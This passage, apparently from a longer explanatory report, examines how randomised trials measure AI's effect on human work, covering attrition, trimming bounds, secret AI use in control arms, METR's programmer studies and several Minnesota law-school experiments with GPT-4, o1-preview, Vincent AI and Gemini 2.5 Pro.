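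Neither end of the range is likely. To reach 3 points, all 90 extra answers would have to be better than all of the other 65. To reach the top end, every extra answer would have to come from the very bottom, which is the researchers' reasoning taken to its extreme. Krueger and Whitmore (2000) faced a similar problem in *The Effect of Attending a Small Class in the Early Grades*, which found that pupils randomly assigned to small classes were more likely to take a college entrance exam later. One of their estimates assumed the additional test-takers were the weakest. Lee later showed that such an estimate is the largest effect compatible with the data, so it is not a best guess. In BenGER the extra answers may well have been closer to average, because a good model can lift a weak writer to an average score.

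The range also depends heavily on what share of the assigned tasks was unaided. If it was only 40%, the assignment would explain part of the imbalance between 65 and 155, and skipping would explain less. The share to trim would fall to 37%, and the gain would lie between about 8 and 24 points.

### Whether everyone who finishes unaided would finish with AI

Lee points out that the data cannot confirm the assumption behind the bounds, because nobody sees what the same person would have done in the other arm. The assumption looks reasonable for BenGER because people in the co-creation arm had everything the unaided arm had, plus the option of using a model, and all 23 people who wrote unaided also wrote with AI.

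But the assumption has to hold for every person and every case. A student who came to practise for the state exam might have skipped a case with AI but written the same one without it. *Robustify and Tighten the Lee Bounds* (2023), which develops a weaker version of the assumption, argues more generally that even among people with the same background, it may be too much to require that nobody reacts in the opposite direction.

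Researchers can sometimes do without the assumption, but according to Lee, only if the completion rates of the two arms add up to more than 100%. Otherwise, there might be no one who would answer in both arms. If the organisers offered all 15 cases to all 33 participants, half of them with AI, the completion rates were about 26% and 63%, which add up to 89%, so the data would set no useful bounds. If participants saw fewer cases, the rates were higher and useful bounds might be possible.

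More information about the participants could also narrow the range. Lee proves that trimming separately within groups, such as levels of training, never widens the bounds and often tightens them. *Generalized Lee Bounds* (2020) builds on this idea. In BenGER, assuming equal assignment, trimming would discard 82% of the laypeople's co-created answers but only 32% of the students'. Trimming properly within groups requires the individual scores in each group.

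### What the skipped answers would have scored

Trimming bounds apply only to tasks that a person would have answered whether or not they had AI. The researchers' claim is about everyone, including people who skipped tasks, so it depends on how good the missing unaided answers would have been.

Under the same assumptions, 65 of every 155 people who finish a case with AI would also have finished it unaided, with an average of 50.0. The other 90 would have skipped it. Let *x* be the average they would have scored if someone had made them write it anyway. The gain for the whole group is then

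gain = 65.7 − (0.42 × 50.0 + 0.58 × *x*)

If the skipped answers would have averaged 40, the gain is about 21.5 points. If they would have averaged 60, it is about 9.9. At 50, the average of the answers people wrote, it is the observed 15.7. Calling 15.7 a lower bound therefore assumes that the skipped answers would have averaged no more than the written ones, which the data alone cannot establish. If their average could be anything from 0 to 100, the gain could be anything from −13 to 45 points.

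*x* is plausibly below 50. Laypeople wrote few unaided answers, people abandoned unaided submissions far more often than aided ones, and people tend to avoid exams they expect to do badly in. But experienced graduates also skipped a lot, and the only comparison of the same people with and without AI gave a smaller gain. Nagl and colleagues have not shown that 15.7 points understates the gain, though they may well be right.

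Some of the missing evidence should be easy to get, because the team has released its participants' solutions and self-reported training levels. Other researchers could use these to compare average scores by group and by case, and to replace the bell curve with the real distribution of scores. Replacing the assumption of equal assignment would require a record of which cases each participant was offered in each arm and which they declined. Even with that record, *x* would remain a guess unless the people who skipped unaided cases went back and wrote them.

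## Trials in which people avoided or left one arm

Other experiments have also lost people and tasks, though not always at the same stage as the German one. If people stay away or hold back tasks before the researchers assign the arms, the rest are still split at random, so the comparison is sound but covers a narrower set of people and tasks than the researchers wanted. The arms may no longer be comparable when people leave after learning their assignment. Unequal losses of this kind are called **differential attrition**.

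### Programmers who would not work without AI

METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, began a trial in August 2025 with 57 open-source programmers. The programmers submitted more than 800 tasks from their own projects. After each submission, METR decided at random whether the programmer could use AI for that task, then compared how long tasks took with and without it. These were real programming jobs rather than exam questions, but any trial with an unaided arm has to find people who will work without AI.

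Becker, Rush and colleagues reported the results in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* in February 2026, alongside those of an earlier METR study. Ten of the programmers had taken part in both studies.

| Participants | Time per task with AI | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Early-2025 study | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| Later study, returning programmers | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
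| Later study, new programmers | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

The slowdown in the top row is out of date because it was measured with tools that programmers used between February and June 2025. The two later estimates suggest a speed-up, but both intervals include zero. The researchers also consider these estimates unreliable because some programmers and tasks were missing from the trials.

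Some programmers declined to take part because they did not want to do half of their work without AI. Of those who joined, between 30% and 50% told METR (2026) that they had withheld some tasks to avoid doing them without AI. The share of tasks they withheld is unknown. One programmer described avoiding tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it.

Suppose AI cuts the time for half of all tasks by 60% and for the other half by 4%, an average saving of 32%. If programmers submit only tasks of the second kind, even a perfectly randomised trial will measure a saving of 4%. That figure is correct for the submitted tasks but far too low for all the programmers' work.

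METR's programmers held tasks back because they expected AI to save them a lot of time, so METR infers that its estimates are probably a lower bound. The similar argument about the German study is weaker because it depends on how well the people who skipped would have written.

But their expectations may be wrong. In the early-2025 study, programmers overestimated AI's effect on their time by about 40 percentage points. In *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, the blogger TFD (2026) checked whether expectations predicted the time AI saved in the newer data. Programmers had forecast how long each task would take with and without AI before they knew which arm it was in. AI cut the time by about 12% on tasks where they expected it to save at least an hour, compared with 5% on the others. The forecasts seem somewhat informative, although TFD chose the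 one-hour cut-off partly because it gave a larger difference, and calculated no uncertainty intervals.

TFD then assumed that half of the tasks and programmers were missing and that their gains would have been near the top of the observed range. This raised the overall speed-up from 6% to about 20%. TFD chose these assumptions to favour a large speed-up, so the result suggests that selection could hide a moderate gain. The exercise can't rule out a much larger gain, because the missing tasks may be unlike any in the data.

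Lower pay may also have kept people away. METR paid $150 an hour in the first study and $50 in the second. The researchers think higher expectations of AI were the main reason for the selection, but that the pay cut probably contributed. Both changed between the two studies, so the researchers cannot separate their effects with these data.

Some programmers were also less likely to finish a task once it had been assigned to be done without AI, and one finished none of those tasks. If people gave up mainly on tasks that were going slowly, the remaining times without AI are too short on average, which again makes AI look less helpful than it is.

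Each of METR's possible remedies has a drawback. Shorter, better-paid experiments would probably persuade more people to follow the rules, but they are expensive. Assigning each programmer to one arm for all their tasks would give them less reason to withhold particular tasks, but more people might then refuse to join, and the estimate would be less precise. Giving everyone the same task stops them from choosing tasks, though they can still decline to take part.

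METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (November 2026) reported a pilot of the fixed-task design in which nobody had to work without AI. Participants were randomly assigned Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6 and had eight hours to make a program for training AI models run faster. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the level that people with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. This design removes the main reason for avoiding an arm. However, an exam experiment built this way could show only that a new model leads to better answers than an old one, not how much either improves on unaided work.

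Surveys can reach people who would never join such a trial. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, and the median respondent believed AI made them three times as fast. But only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, so the survey also has a selection problem, and the respondents may be as mistaken about their speed as the programmers were in early 2025. METR also expects that randomised trials may become more expensive as the extra effort of working without AI grows.

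### Students who dropped out of the arm without AI

In *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide*, Anand and Idan (2026) recruited 179 students at Texas A&M University, most of them engineers, to teach themselves how language models work by studying for at least three hours a day on three consecutive days. One arm could use only the free version of ChatGPT. The other could use anything except a language model, including textbooks, videos and classmates. Afterwards, the students still taking part sat an exam with 28 multiple-choice questions, so the trial measured what they had learned rather than what they could write with AI.

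Twenty people left the no-AI arm before the exam, and nine left the AI arm. Among those who sat the exam, people in the AI arm earned an average of 56% of the available points, and people in the no-AI arm earned 48%.

Anand and Idan write that they analysed only people who finished, "so estimates are not mechanically driven by missing outcomes". This is true only in that nobody who missed the exam was counted as scoring zero. The comparison can still be biased, because the finishers in one arm may differ from those in the other. In the same part of the paper, they say that the dropouts biased the outcome in favour of the AI arm, so their first claim can't be taken as reassurance.

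They do adjust for the students' earlier test scores, grades, gender and study preferences. This would remove the bias if the students who left would have done as well as the students who stayed and matched them on all of these. But someone who quits after a day of reading textbooks may have less time or determination than someone with the same grades who carries on.

The direction of the bias is also less clear than Anand and Idan suggest. They think having to study without AI undermined students' motivation to continue. If so, the least motivated students probably left, and those who remained were unusually determined. The average score in the arm without AI would then be too high and the measured gain from AI too small, the opposite of what they conclude. The bias would favour the AI arm only if the students who left were better than those who stayed, perhaps because strong students had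 busier schedules. Most of those who left cited illness or scheduling conflicts, which is consistent with either explanation.

Trimming bounds would show how much the difference in dropout could affect the estimated gain, but the researchers do not calculate them or report how many people started in each arm. If each arm started with 90 people, about 14% of the AI arm's results would have to be trimmed, and the gain would lie between about 1 and 15 percentage points. If 60 people started without AI and 120 with it, 28% would have to be trimmed, and the range would run from a loss of 4 points to a gain of 20. Unequal arms seem more likely, because with equal arms the difference in dropout would not be as statistically significant as the researchers report. Both ranges assume roughly bell-shaped scores and exclude sampling error.

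The trial paid people only if they finished, which is a common remedy for dropout. But it paid $50 for at least nine hours of study plus two exams, or less than $6 an hour. The top 10% on the final exam earned another $150, which would hardly have tempted struggling students. A higher payment for finishing might have kept more of them.

A better remedy would have been to invite the dropouts to sit the multiple-choice exam anyway, since people can take it without completing the study days. Their scores would have restored the original groups, and the comparison would have measured the effect of being assigned to study with AI, including any tendency to give up without it. This remedy is not available when the outcome is the work itself, such as a legal case solution, because someone who refuses to write one unaided produces nothing to grade.

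### Employees who submitted no document

When both arms of a trial have AI, the more demanding arm can also lose more people. Farach, Cambon and colleagues (2026), in *Scaffolding Human–AI Collaboration*, ran a trial during a training day for 388 employees of the clothing retailer Gap. Everyone had Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant, so the trial compared ways of working with AI and cannot show whether AI helps. The researchers all worked for Microsoft.

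The employees did one task in pairs and then another alone. In the control arm, pairs wrote a plan for adopting AI, using Copilot however they liked. They then had ordinary training in Copilot's features before the individual task. In the treated arm, each pair had to meet by video, talk the plan through and have Copilot draft it from a transcript of the conversation. Their later training encouraged them to treat Copilot as a "thought partner".

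For the individual task, people wrote a response to concerns about privacy, job losses and AI's energy use. Of the 194 people in each arm, 123 in the control arm submitted a document but only 87 in the treated arm did. An LLM judge gave the control documents an average of 17.3 points out of 20 and the treated ones 18.1. The trimming bounds work as in the German example, except that the control arm is now the fuller one:

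1. The control arm has 123 − 87 = 36 extra documents, and 36/123 is about 29%. This is the share of control documents to discard.
2. If the extra documents were the best ones, all 36 had perfect scores, because 76 control documents did. Without them, the control average falls to about 16.2, and the treated arm is ahead by 1.9 points.
3. If the extra documents were the worst ones, almost all of the remaining 87 are perfect. The control average rises to about 19.7, and the treated arm is behind by 1.6 points.

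The published bounds on the effect of the thought-partner training are −1.58 and +1.90 points, so the training might have improved the documents or made them worse. The researchers also reported a more favourable result, using a measure they chose after seeing how many documents got full marks. Among submitted documents, 77% in the treated arm had a perfect score, against 62% in the control arm. But among everyone assigned to each arm, 35% of treated people (67 of 194) produced a perfect document, against 39% of control people (76 of 194), so the treated arm does better only when people who submitted nothing are excluded.

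The exercise was the last of a full day, and some people had already gone home. People in the treated arm had also just been through a frustrating pair task, in which many pairs could not connect for their call. If the most tired or least able people gave up, the treated average is too high. But busy, capable people may also have left early, so the direction of the bias is unknown.

The result is much clearer on the pair task. In the control arm, 93 of 97 pairs produced a plan, and they scored an average of 15.6 points out of 22. Only 71 of 97 treated pairs produced one, with an average of 10.7. The bounds on the difference run from −7.01 to −3.34, so the treated arm did worse even under the assumption most favourable to it. The share to trim is about 24%, not much less than on the individual task, but the gap between the arms was large enough that both bounds are still below zero.

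However, the bounds account only for missing documents. The entire control arm worked in the morning and the treated arm in the afternoon, so tiredness or technical trouble later in the day could explain part of the gap. The LLM judge also tended to score longer documents higher, and the control pairs averaged 740 words, compared with 454 in the treated arm. Adjusting for length reduces the gap by a third.

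Farach and colleagues also analysed whether people submitted anything, because for a company a missing document is itself a result. This analysis includes everyone assigned to an arm and doesn't require guessing the missing scores. More time, reliable video calls and holding the individual task earlier in the day would probably have reduced the losses.

### Students who chose their own arm

In *Experiment*, Konstanta describes a graduate course on IT management at Copenhagen Business School. The professor let students write their final take-home exam without AI, as in previous years, or use AI and attach a "transparency appendix" explaining how. More than half chose AI, although they were unsure how the school would grade such work.

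This comparison would be poor even if no students were missing, because they chose whether to use AI. Konstanta's written account gives no grades for the two groups, but even a large difference between them would be weak evidence of AI's effect. The comparison would understate the gain if the students who chose AI were weak writers who wanted help, and overstate it if they were confident students who were happy to try something new. The extra appendix might also have put off students who were short of time.

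Trimming bounds don't help here because they depend on random assignment having made the arms alike. Comparing students with similar earlier grades would remove some of the differences between the arms, but not those in confidence or skill with AI.

People dropped out of the other trials, but few students would drop out of a trial held during an exam, because they have to hand something in to pass. But because the grade counts, it would be hard to justify choosing at random who may use AI. One solution is to split the exam into two comparable parts and have every student write one with AI and one without, with the AI part chosen at random for each student. All students then have the same access to AI overall, and the researchers get a paired estimate for nearly the whole class. A school could also run this kind of trial in a compulsory practice exam that does not affect the final grade.

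### Secret AI use in the unaided arm

People who dislike working without AI can also stay in the unaided arm and use it secretly. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation (2026)*, a set of 33 recommendations, lists this "contamination" and attrition among the threats to such trials and advises researchers to monitor whether people follow the rules. Secret use usually makes the measured gain too small, because some of the "unaided" answers benefit from AI.

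Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues (2026), in *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*, estimated how common it was in their trial. In late 2025, 1,174 adults in Argentina answered an email from a fictional boss about a business problem. The treated arm had an assistant based on GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model since replaced by newer ones. The researchers told everyone not to consult outside sources, recorded when people left the web page and saved each draft once a minute.

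In the control arm, 31% left the page during the task. The researchers found direct evidence of AI use, such as emojis or pieces of a chatbot conversation, in the drafts of 6% of control participants. Another 7% left the page and had a sudden jump in word count, similar to the jumps in the drafts of people who used the assistant. Adding the two groups gives an estimate that 13% of the control arm used AI. This could be too high if some people pasted in text they had written elsewhere, or too low if others read an AI's answer on their phone and retyped it in their own words.

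Secret AI use in the control arm probably hid a noticeable part of the gain, though the gain was still large enough to show. Among participants with less education, 81% of the treated arm used the assistant and about 11% of the control arm secretly used AI, a difference of 70 percentage points. The measured gain was 1.24 standard deviations. If secret users benefited as much as everyone else, a control arm with no AI use would have widened the difference to 81 points and raised the gain to 1.24 × 81/70, or about 1.44. For participants with more education, the same calculation raises the gain from 0.83 to about 1.01.

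Completion rates in this trial were nearly equal, at 64% with the assistant and 66% without, whereas some other trials lost many more people from one arm. The task took only about 20 minutes and paid up to $18, so finishing it unaided was not much of a burden. But some people who would have dropped out of a stricter trial may have stayed because they could cheat.

Researchers can make cheating harder by having people write in a supervised room on computers without internet access. But this also removes the legal databases and web searches that many professionals normally use when working without AI, so the measured gain would partly reflect the loss of those tools. Recording people's screens keeps the tools available and exposes most secret AI use, though not use on a phone. Either measure makes the unaided arm less pleasant, so preventing cheating may lead more people to drop out.

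## Minnesota law students, from GPT-4 exams in 2023 to the trial of 2026

Daniel Schwarcz, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, has run four experiments with various colleagues on students doing legal work with AI. The experiments began in 2023 with exams and GPT-4, which OpenAI released that March. By 2026, they used legal memos and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Over that time, the largest measured improvements in written work grew from a few percent to more than 50%. But the researchers also changed the tasks, the grading and the design, so better models may explain only part of this growth.

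### Exams retaken with GPT-4

Choi and Schwarcz (2023), in *AI Assistance in Legal Analysis*, compared law students' exam results with and without GPT-4. Forty-eight students first sat their real final exam without AI. They then had some training in writing prompts and sat another exam on which they could use GPT-4, according to Duncan (2023), in *High-flying law students perform worse in exams when using AI*. They did far better with GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions, by 29 percentage points according to JD Journal, but it made no significant difference on complex essay questions.

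Students at the bottom of the class gained about 45 percentile points with GPT-4, while those at the top lost about 20. A percentile is a rank, so a student who climbs from the 10th percentile to the 55th has overtaken 45% of the group, but the student's exam score may have risen by much less. News reports, including one that Practice Source reposted, described these changes in rank as percentage points, and the average gain of 29 may also be a change in rank.

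The multiple-choice gain also came from people with little legal training. In *Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz, 2024), undergraduates answered the basic questions and some straightforward essays, while upper-level law students answered the harder essays. The undergraduates gained a lot on the basic questions and very little on their essays, so the type of question mattered. The law students gained even less, but they may have needed less help.

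Comparing volunteers with their own earlier exam gives weaker evidence than assigning people at random. It removes differences between people, as the paired estimate in the German study did. But everyone here worked without AI first, so any other change between the two exams could be mistaken for an effect of AI. The later exam may have been easier or harder, and the students had already practised on the real one. They presumably tried harder on the real exam, because it counted towards their degree.

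Suppose the volunteers average 60 on the real exam and 72 on the later one with GPT-4. If they would have averaged 66 on the later exam without GPT-4, it accounts for only six of the 12 points. To estimate that 66, researchers would have to randomly assign some of the volunteers to take the later exam without AI.

The results for weak and strong students are even less certain. Some students at the bottom of the class had probably had a bad day and would have done better on any second exam, which is called regression to the mean. Choi and Schwarcz acknowledged several limitations of their method, and Choi and colleagues later cited the study as an example of research with "imperfectly matched" groups.

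GPT-4 also took the exams alone. With basic prompts it performed like a mediocre student, but with the best prompts it outscored the average student, whether or not the student had access to GPT-4. By that comparison, synergy was already negative in 2023. Choosing the best of several prompts probably overstates the model's performance somewhat, since a prompt's success on a few exams is partly luck.

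### Four drafting tasks in the summer of 2023

Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz next ran a randomised trial of GPT-4 with tasks that a junior lawyer might get, partly because they doubted that exam results carry over to practice. The students worked at home on four documents:

- a complaint to start a lawsuit in federal court
- a contract between a homeowner and a house painter
- a one-page section of an employee handbook about breaks for pumping breast milk
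- a memo advising a client whether a product that contains an allergen needs a warning label

The students first watched about two hours of training videos on using GPT-4 for legal work. One randomly chosen group then used it for the complaint and the contract, and the other used it for the handbook and the memo. Everyone did the four tasks in the same order.

Participants had to finish all four tasks, so unlike people in the German study, they could not skip the unaided ones and still do the others. Twenty-two dropped out, and the researchers replaced them from a waiting list to stay close to their target of 60 students. Fifty-nine finished. The two groups' first-semester grades averaged 3.35 and 3.34, so the replacements don't seem to have unbalanced the groups.

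For each task, one of the three researchers graded all the answers against a rubric, without knowing which students had used GPT-4. The grades were on the four-point scale used by American law schools, where 3.0 is a B. Students recorded their own working time.

| Task | Grade unaided | Grade with GPT-4 | Difference (95% interval) | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complaint | 3.14 | 3.31 | 0.17 (−0.03 to 0.37) | 24% |
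| Contract | 3.00 | 3.24 | 0.24 (0.07 to 0.41) | 32% |
| Handbook | 3.20 | 3.26 | 0.07 (−0.07 to 0.21) | 21% |
| Memo | 2.92 | 2.85 | −0.07 (−0.34 to 0.18) | 12% |

Only the contract shows a clear gain in quality. The gain is about two thirds of the step from a B to a B+, or roughly half a standard deviation, which is less than half the standardized gain in the German study. GPT-4 clearly saved time on all four tasks. On average, the four tasks together would take a student about eight and a half hours unaided and just under seven with GPT-4, a saving of 19%.

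The instructions probably made AI's benefit show up more as saved time than as better answers. Students had to imagine a client who wanted a small bill, and to stop as soon as they would feel comfortable handing the work to a supervisor. They also earned a flat $300 however long they took. The German participants had no client's bill to keep down, so they had more reason to spend any time they saved on improving their answers.

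GPT-4's limits at the time may also explain why it helped so little with the memo, which required students to read four court decisions. The model could not take in more than two or three pages at once, so students had to paste in the decisions piece by piece, and several complained that this slowed them down. Without knowing their grades, the students ranked GPT-4's usefulness on the four tasks in the same order as the measured gains, which suggests they noticed where it helped.

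Choi and colleagues also report that GPT-4 helped weaker students most on the complaint and the contract. If so, students' grades on unaided work should predict their grades on these tasks less strongly when they use GPT-4, and they did. Among students who drafted the complaint unaided, those who had done one grade point better on their other unaided task averaged 0.66 points more on the complaint. Among students who drafted it with GPT-4, the difference was only 0.16 points. For the contract, the figure fell from 0.56 to 0.19.

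However, the two figures in each pair come from different tasks. Students who drafted the complaint unaided had also drafted the contract unaided, so the contract was the predictor. For students who drafted the complaint with GPT-4, the predictors were the handbook and the memo. The comparison is valid only if every task predicts the others equally well, which the researchers say they assume.

Their own results make that doubtful. Among students who worked unaided, grades on the complaint and the contract predicted each other well, but a one-point higher grade on the memo predicted a handbook grade only 0.01 points higher. The weaker link with GPT-4 may therefore reflect poor predictors rather than levelling. The spread of grades is a more direct sign of levelling. The standard deviation of contract grades was 0.56 unaided and 0.40 with GPT-4, as levelling would produce, although with about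 30 students in each group, some of the difference could be chance.

### Six tasks with o1-preview or Vincent AI

In *AI-Powered Lawyering* (2026), Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues tested two newer tools in October and November 2024. One was o1-preview, an early reasoning model from OpenAI that spends extra computation planning before it answers. The other was Vincent AI, from the legal technology company vLex. Vincent finds relevant material in a legal database and gives it to the language model GPT-4o to use in its answer, a technique called **retrieval-augmented generation**. Vincent also supplies ready-made prompts for common legal tasks.

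The participants were 127 law students at the Universities of Minnesota and Michigan, according to *New Research from Michigan Law Professors Supports Real-World Value of AI* (Needham, 2025). (*Is AI Accurate Enough for Legal Work?*, from Clio, which now sells Vincent, gives 137 for the published version.) Each student did six tasks, including a client email, a persuasive letter, an analysis of a complaint and a non-disclosure agreement. They did two tasks unaided, two with o1-preview and two with Vincent. Three randomly formed groups rotated through these conditions, with one group in each condition on every task, so a difficult task could not lower the results of one condition more than another.

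Law professors marked accuracy, analysis, organisation, clarity and professionalism from 1 to 7, and the quality score was the average of the five marks. The trial's public record, *The Impact of Specialized AI tools for Lawyering Tasks* (AEA RCT Registry, 2024), lists these measures and a planned sample of 153. The researchers registered the trial more than six weeks after it ended, so the record cannot prove that they chose their measures before seeing results. Two law firms and the two law schools paid for the research. OpenAI and vLex gave the students free access but no money.

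Both tools improved quality on four of the six tasks. LawSites' *Another New Study of Legal AI Shows Some Models Can Significantly Improve* (2025) reports that the gains in the 2025 preprint were about 10% to 28% with o1-preview and 8% to 15% with Vincent. Most of the improvement was in clarity, organisation and professionalism, though o1-preview also improved the legal analysis on three tasks. The evidence on accuracy was mixed for both tools, and neither improved the non-disclosure agreement, the only contract in the set.

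The 2025 preprint of *AI-Powered Lawyering* reported productivity gains of 38% to 115% for Vincent and 34% to 140% for o1-preview. The published article reports gains of 50% to 130% on five of the six tasks, but its abstract doesn't separate the tools. The overall range is narrower than in the preprint, and the conclusion is the same.

Productivity here means the quality score divided by the minutes taken, so speed can raise it a lot. If AI raises quality by 10% and cuts time by 30%, productivity rises by 57% (1.10 / 0.70 − 1), and it would rise by 43% even with no change in quality. But the largest reported gains are too large to follow from the average changes in quality and time. In the preprint, Vincent raised quality by at most 15% and cut time by at most 37%. Even if both happened on the same task, productivity would rise by 83%, yet the reported gains are as high as 115%. For o1-preview,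 the same calculation gives at most 78%, compared with the reported 140%.

The likely explanation is that the researchers divided quality by time for each student and then averaged the results, which gives a lot of weight to students who finish very quickly. Suppose two students both score 5, one in 20 minutes and the other in 100. Their ratios average 0.15 points per minute, but together they earned 10 points in 120 minutes, or 0.083 per minute. A law firm estimating how much more work its staff could finish in a week needs the second kind of figure, total points divided by total time. By that measure, the gains in this trial would be large but well short of 130%.

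The researchers also counted hallucinations, such as invented court cases. In the preprint, work done with o1-preview contained 11 and work done with Vincent contained three. Students without AI produced about as many as students with Vincent. vLex's *Ready for Primetime* (2025), a press release, reports slightly fewer hallucinations with Vincent than without AI, but the counts are too low for a small difference to mean much.

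If all 127 students did two tasks in each condition, there were about 254 pieces of work per condition, so at most one in 23 contained a hallucination even with o1-preview. That is still too many for lawyers, who have a duty to verify what they cite. The difference between the tools is less certain than the counts suggest, at 11 hallucinations with o1-preview and three with Vincent. If both tools produced hallucinations at the same rate and the 14 cases were independent, a split at least this uneven would happen about 6% of the time. The evidence favours Vincent, and there is good reason to expect it to do better because it works from real sources.

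### Synthesis with AI, then analysis without it

AI might improve a student's memo while leaving the student with a poorer grasp of the law. Nicholas Bednar, David Cleveland, Allan Erbsen and Schwarcz tested this in *Artificial Intelligence and Human Legal Reasoning*, published in April 2026. About 100 second- and third-year Minnesota law students took part in autumn 2025. According to Midwest Frontier AI's *Does AI Erode Legal Reasoning?*, they did four linked tasks about the restrictions an object's owner can place on how later owners use it.

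1. *Synthesis* (75 minutes): They wrote a memo of about 750 words that combined five legal sources into a single account of the rule and its exceptions.
2. *Comprehension* (10 minutes): They answered six multiple-choice questions without AI or the sources.
3. *Application* (60 minutes): They wrote a second memo that applied the rule to a client's situation. They could consult their synthesis memo but not AI.
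4. *Revision* (20 minutes): They revised the second memo with AI.

The randomly assigned groups differed only in the first task. One group used Gemini 2.5 Pro and was told to check its output against the sources and ask it follow-up questions. The control group worked without AI. Both groups had AI for the revision.

The students with Gemini wrote synthesis memos that were 50% to 70% better than the control group's, according to Minnesota Law's *Research Insights*, and took about 61 minutes rather than 69. The researchers had predicted that these students would then do worse without AI, because they had not worked through the sources in the same way. Instead, they wrote better application memos than the control group. The researchers concluded that using AI early had not reduced comprehension.

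In an interview for the American Arbitration Association's *Can AI Make Lawyers Better?*, Schwarcz attributes the better application memos to a better understanding of the rules. He notes that the advantage disappears once the researchers adjust for the quality of the synthesis memos. This suggests that the advantage came from the first task, but it may not have come from understanding. Students had their synthesis memo in front of them while they wrote the application memo, so the AI group had better notes, which Gemini had helped to write.

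Adjusting for the quality of students' synthesis memos could hide some of the AI group's advantage. A student who writes an excellent memo unaided is probably stronger than one who writes an equally good memo with Gemini, so the adjustment compares weaker students in the AI group with stronger ones in the control group.

The six multiple-choice questions test what students had learned more directly, because nobody had notes. The results show no sign that AI harmed learning, though six questions are too few to detect a small difference. A repeat of the experiment could take away the synthesis memos before the application task. If the AI group still did better, Schwarcz's explanation would be much stronger.

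### The objection about reading time

A commenter on *Does AI degrade human comprehension and reasoning?*, a post on the philosophy blog Leiter Reports, objected that 75 minutes was too short for the control group to absorb the sources. If so, the experiment compared AI-assisted reading with cursory reading, and the AI group's better results would surprise few people.

Schwarcz replied that the sources filled only 12 pages and fewer than 5,000 words, and that the team had set the time limit after trying out the task. The control group took 69.46 minutes on average, which he considers inconsistent with a lack of time. Students could also earn money by doing well. The researchers expected the control group to do better later, so they had good reason to give it enough time.

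An average so close to the limit suggests that many students were still working when time ran out, which weakens the point about the average. If a quarter of them had finished after 55 minutes, the rest would have averaged more than 74. The commenter also asked how the students had divided their time between reading and writing. Schwarcz said there was no way of knowing, and agreed that some would have done better with more time. He explained that the researchers had wanted time to matter because lawyers often work to tight deadlines.

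Most students could probably have read the whole packet. At 200 words a minute, 5,000 words take 25 minutes, although legal sources must be read more slowly and usually more than once. The experiment therefore supports using AI to understand unfamiliar law in about an hour. It doesn't show whether students with AI would also outperform students who had a whole afternoon to read.

### Strong memos that got worse in revision

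In the final task, students with weak application memos usually improved them with Gemini, but students with strong memos often made theirs worse. Schwarcz suspects that tired students with only 20 minutes left accepted too many of the model's changes. In his experience, AI can subtly change the wording of a careful text and make it less precise, and writers may miss this because they know what they meant.

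This may well be right, but nobody revised without AI, so the experiment cannot show that Gemini caused the decline. Tired people rushing through a revision may damage good memos even without AI. Regression to the mean could also explain part of the pattern, since some memos that graders marked very high or very low the first time would have scored closer to the average on a second marking. To separate these explanations, the researchers would have to randomly assign half of the students to revise without AI.

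The researchers advise lawyers not to use AI when they are exhausted or short of time. That advice is sensible, but it goes further than this result supports, because a tired lawyer still has to finish the document and might do worse without AI.

Schwarcz is also cautious about the finding that students performed better after using AI, because a three-hour session cannot show how years of relying on AI would affect a lawyer's skills. He still bans AI for his first-year students.

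### What changed between 2023 and 2026

| When | AI | Tasks | Compared with | Effect on quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | GPT-4 | Law exams | Same students' earlier exam | 29 points on multiple choice, no clear gain on hard essays |
| Summer 2023 | GPT-4 | Four drafting tasks | Randomly assigned group | −0.07 to 0.24 grade points |
| Autumn 2024 | o1-preview, Vincent AI | Six legal tasks | Randomly assigned group | 8% to 28% on four tasks |
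| Autumn 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Synthesis of five sources | Randomly assigned group | 50% to 70% |

The models improved. GPT-4 alone earned grades from C− to B on six law school exams in 2023, according to a paper that Choi and colleagues cite. Two years later, OpenAI's o3 earned between B and A+ on exams at the University of Maryland, as ABA Journal's *Is AI getting better at law school exams?* reports. Gemini 2.5 Pro could compete with law professors. Professors from 14 law schools compared answers to typical first-year questions without knowing who had written them, and generally preferred the answers from Google's AI tools to those from their colleagues, according to ABA Journal's *Artificial intelligence is better tutor than law profs, new study finds*.

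Schwarcz says in the American Arbitration Association interview that GPT-4 hurt some of the stronger students in his earlier research, but that o1-preview and Vincent helped students at every level, including the best. This is probably the clearest sign that the models themselves made a difference, because a model that writes worse than a top student can do little for that student except speed up the work.

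Other results fit this explanation less well. The contract was GPT-4's best task in 2023, yet neither of the newer tools improved the non-disclosure agreement in 2024. Vincent ran on GPT-4o, from the same family as GPT-4, and still produced clear gains, so retrieval, ready-made prompts or the choice of tasks must also have mattered. Strong students lost ground again in the 2025 revision task, although they had a much better model than GPT-4. If AI caused this, the rushed task seems a more likely reason than a weak model.

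The synthesis task was especially well suited to AI. Gemini could easily read all five sources at once, and students did not have to find any law. In 2023, students who wanted GPT-4's help with the memo had to feed it four court decisions in pieces. Some of that difference reflects better technology, but lawyers rarely begin their research with a complete 12-page packet.

The percentages in the table also come from different scales. On the four-point scale of the 2023 trial, average grades for every task fell between 2.85 and 3.31, so even a clearly better contract scored only 8% higher. The 2024 trial used marks from 1 to 7. A rise from 8% to 28% and then to 70% therefore does not mean that AI became several times as helpful. The trend is even harder to interpret because incentives differed. The 2023 students had good reason to hand in adequate work early, while those in 2025 could earn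 more by writing better memos.

Better models are probably the main reason quality started to improve consistently, but the four experiments cannot show how much of the improvement is due to the models. No task appeared in more than one trial, and the 2024 trial did not include GPT-4. Researchers could still measure this by randomly assigning students an old or a new model for the same tasks, with the same graders and time limits. All the models in these experiments have since been replaced, so such a trial would also show whether newer ones improve quality further on tasks where Gemini 2.5 Pro already did well.

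## A business-school case exam and a study of who should write the first draft

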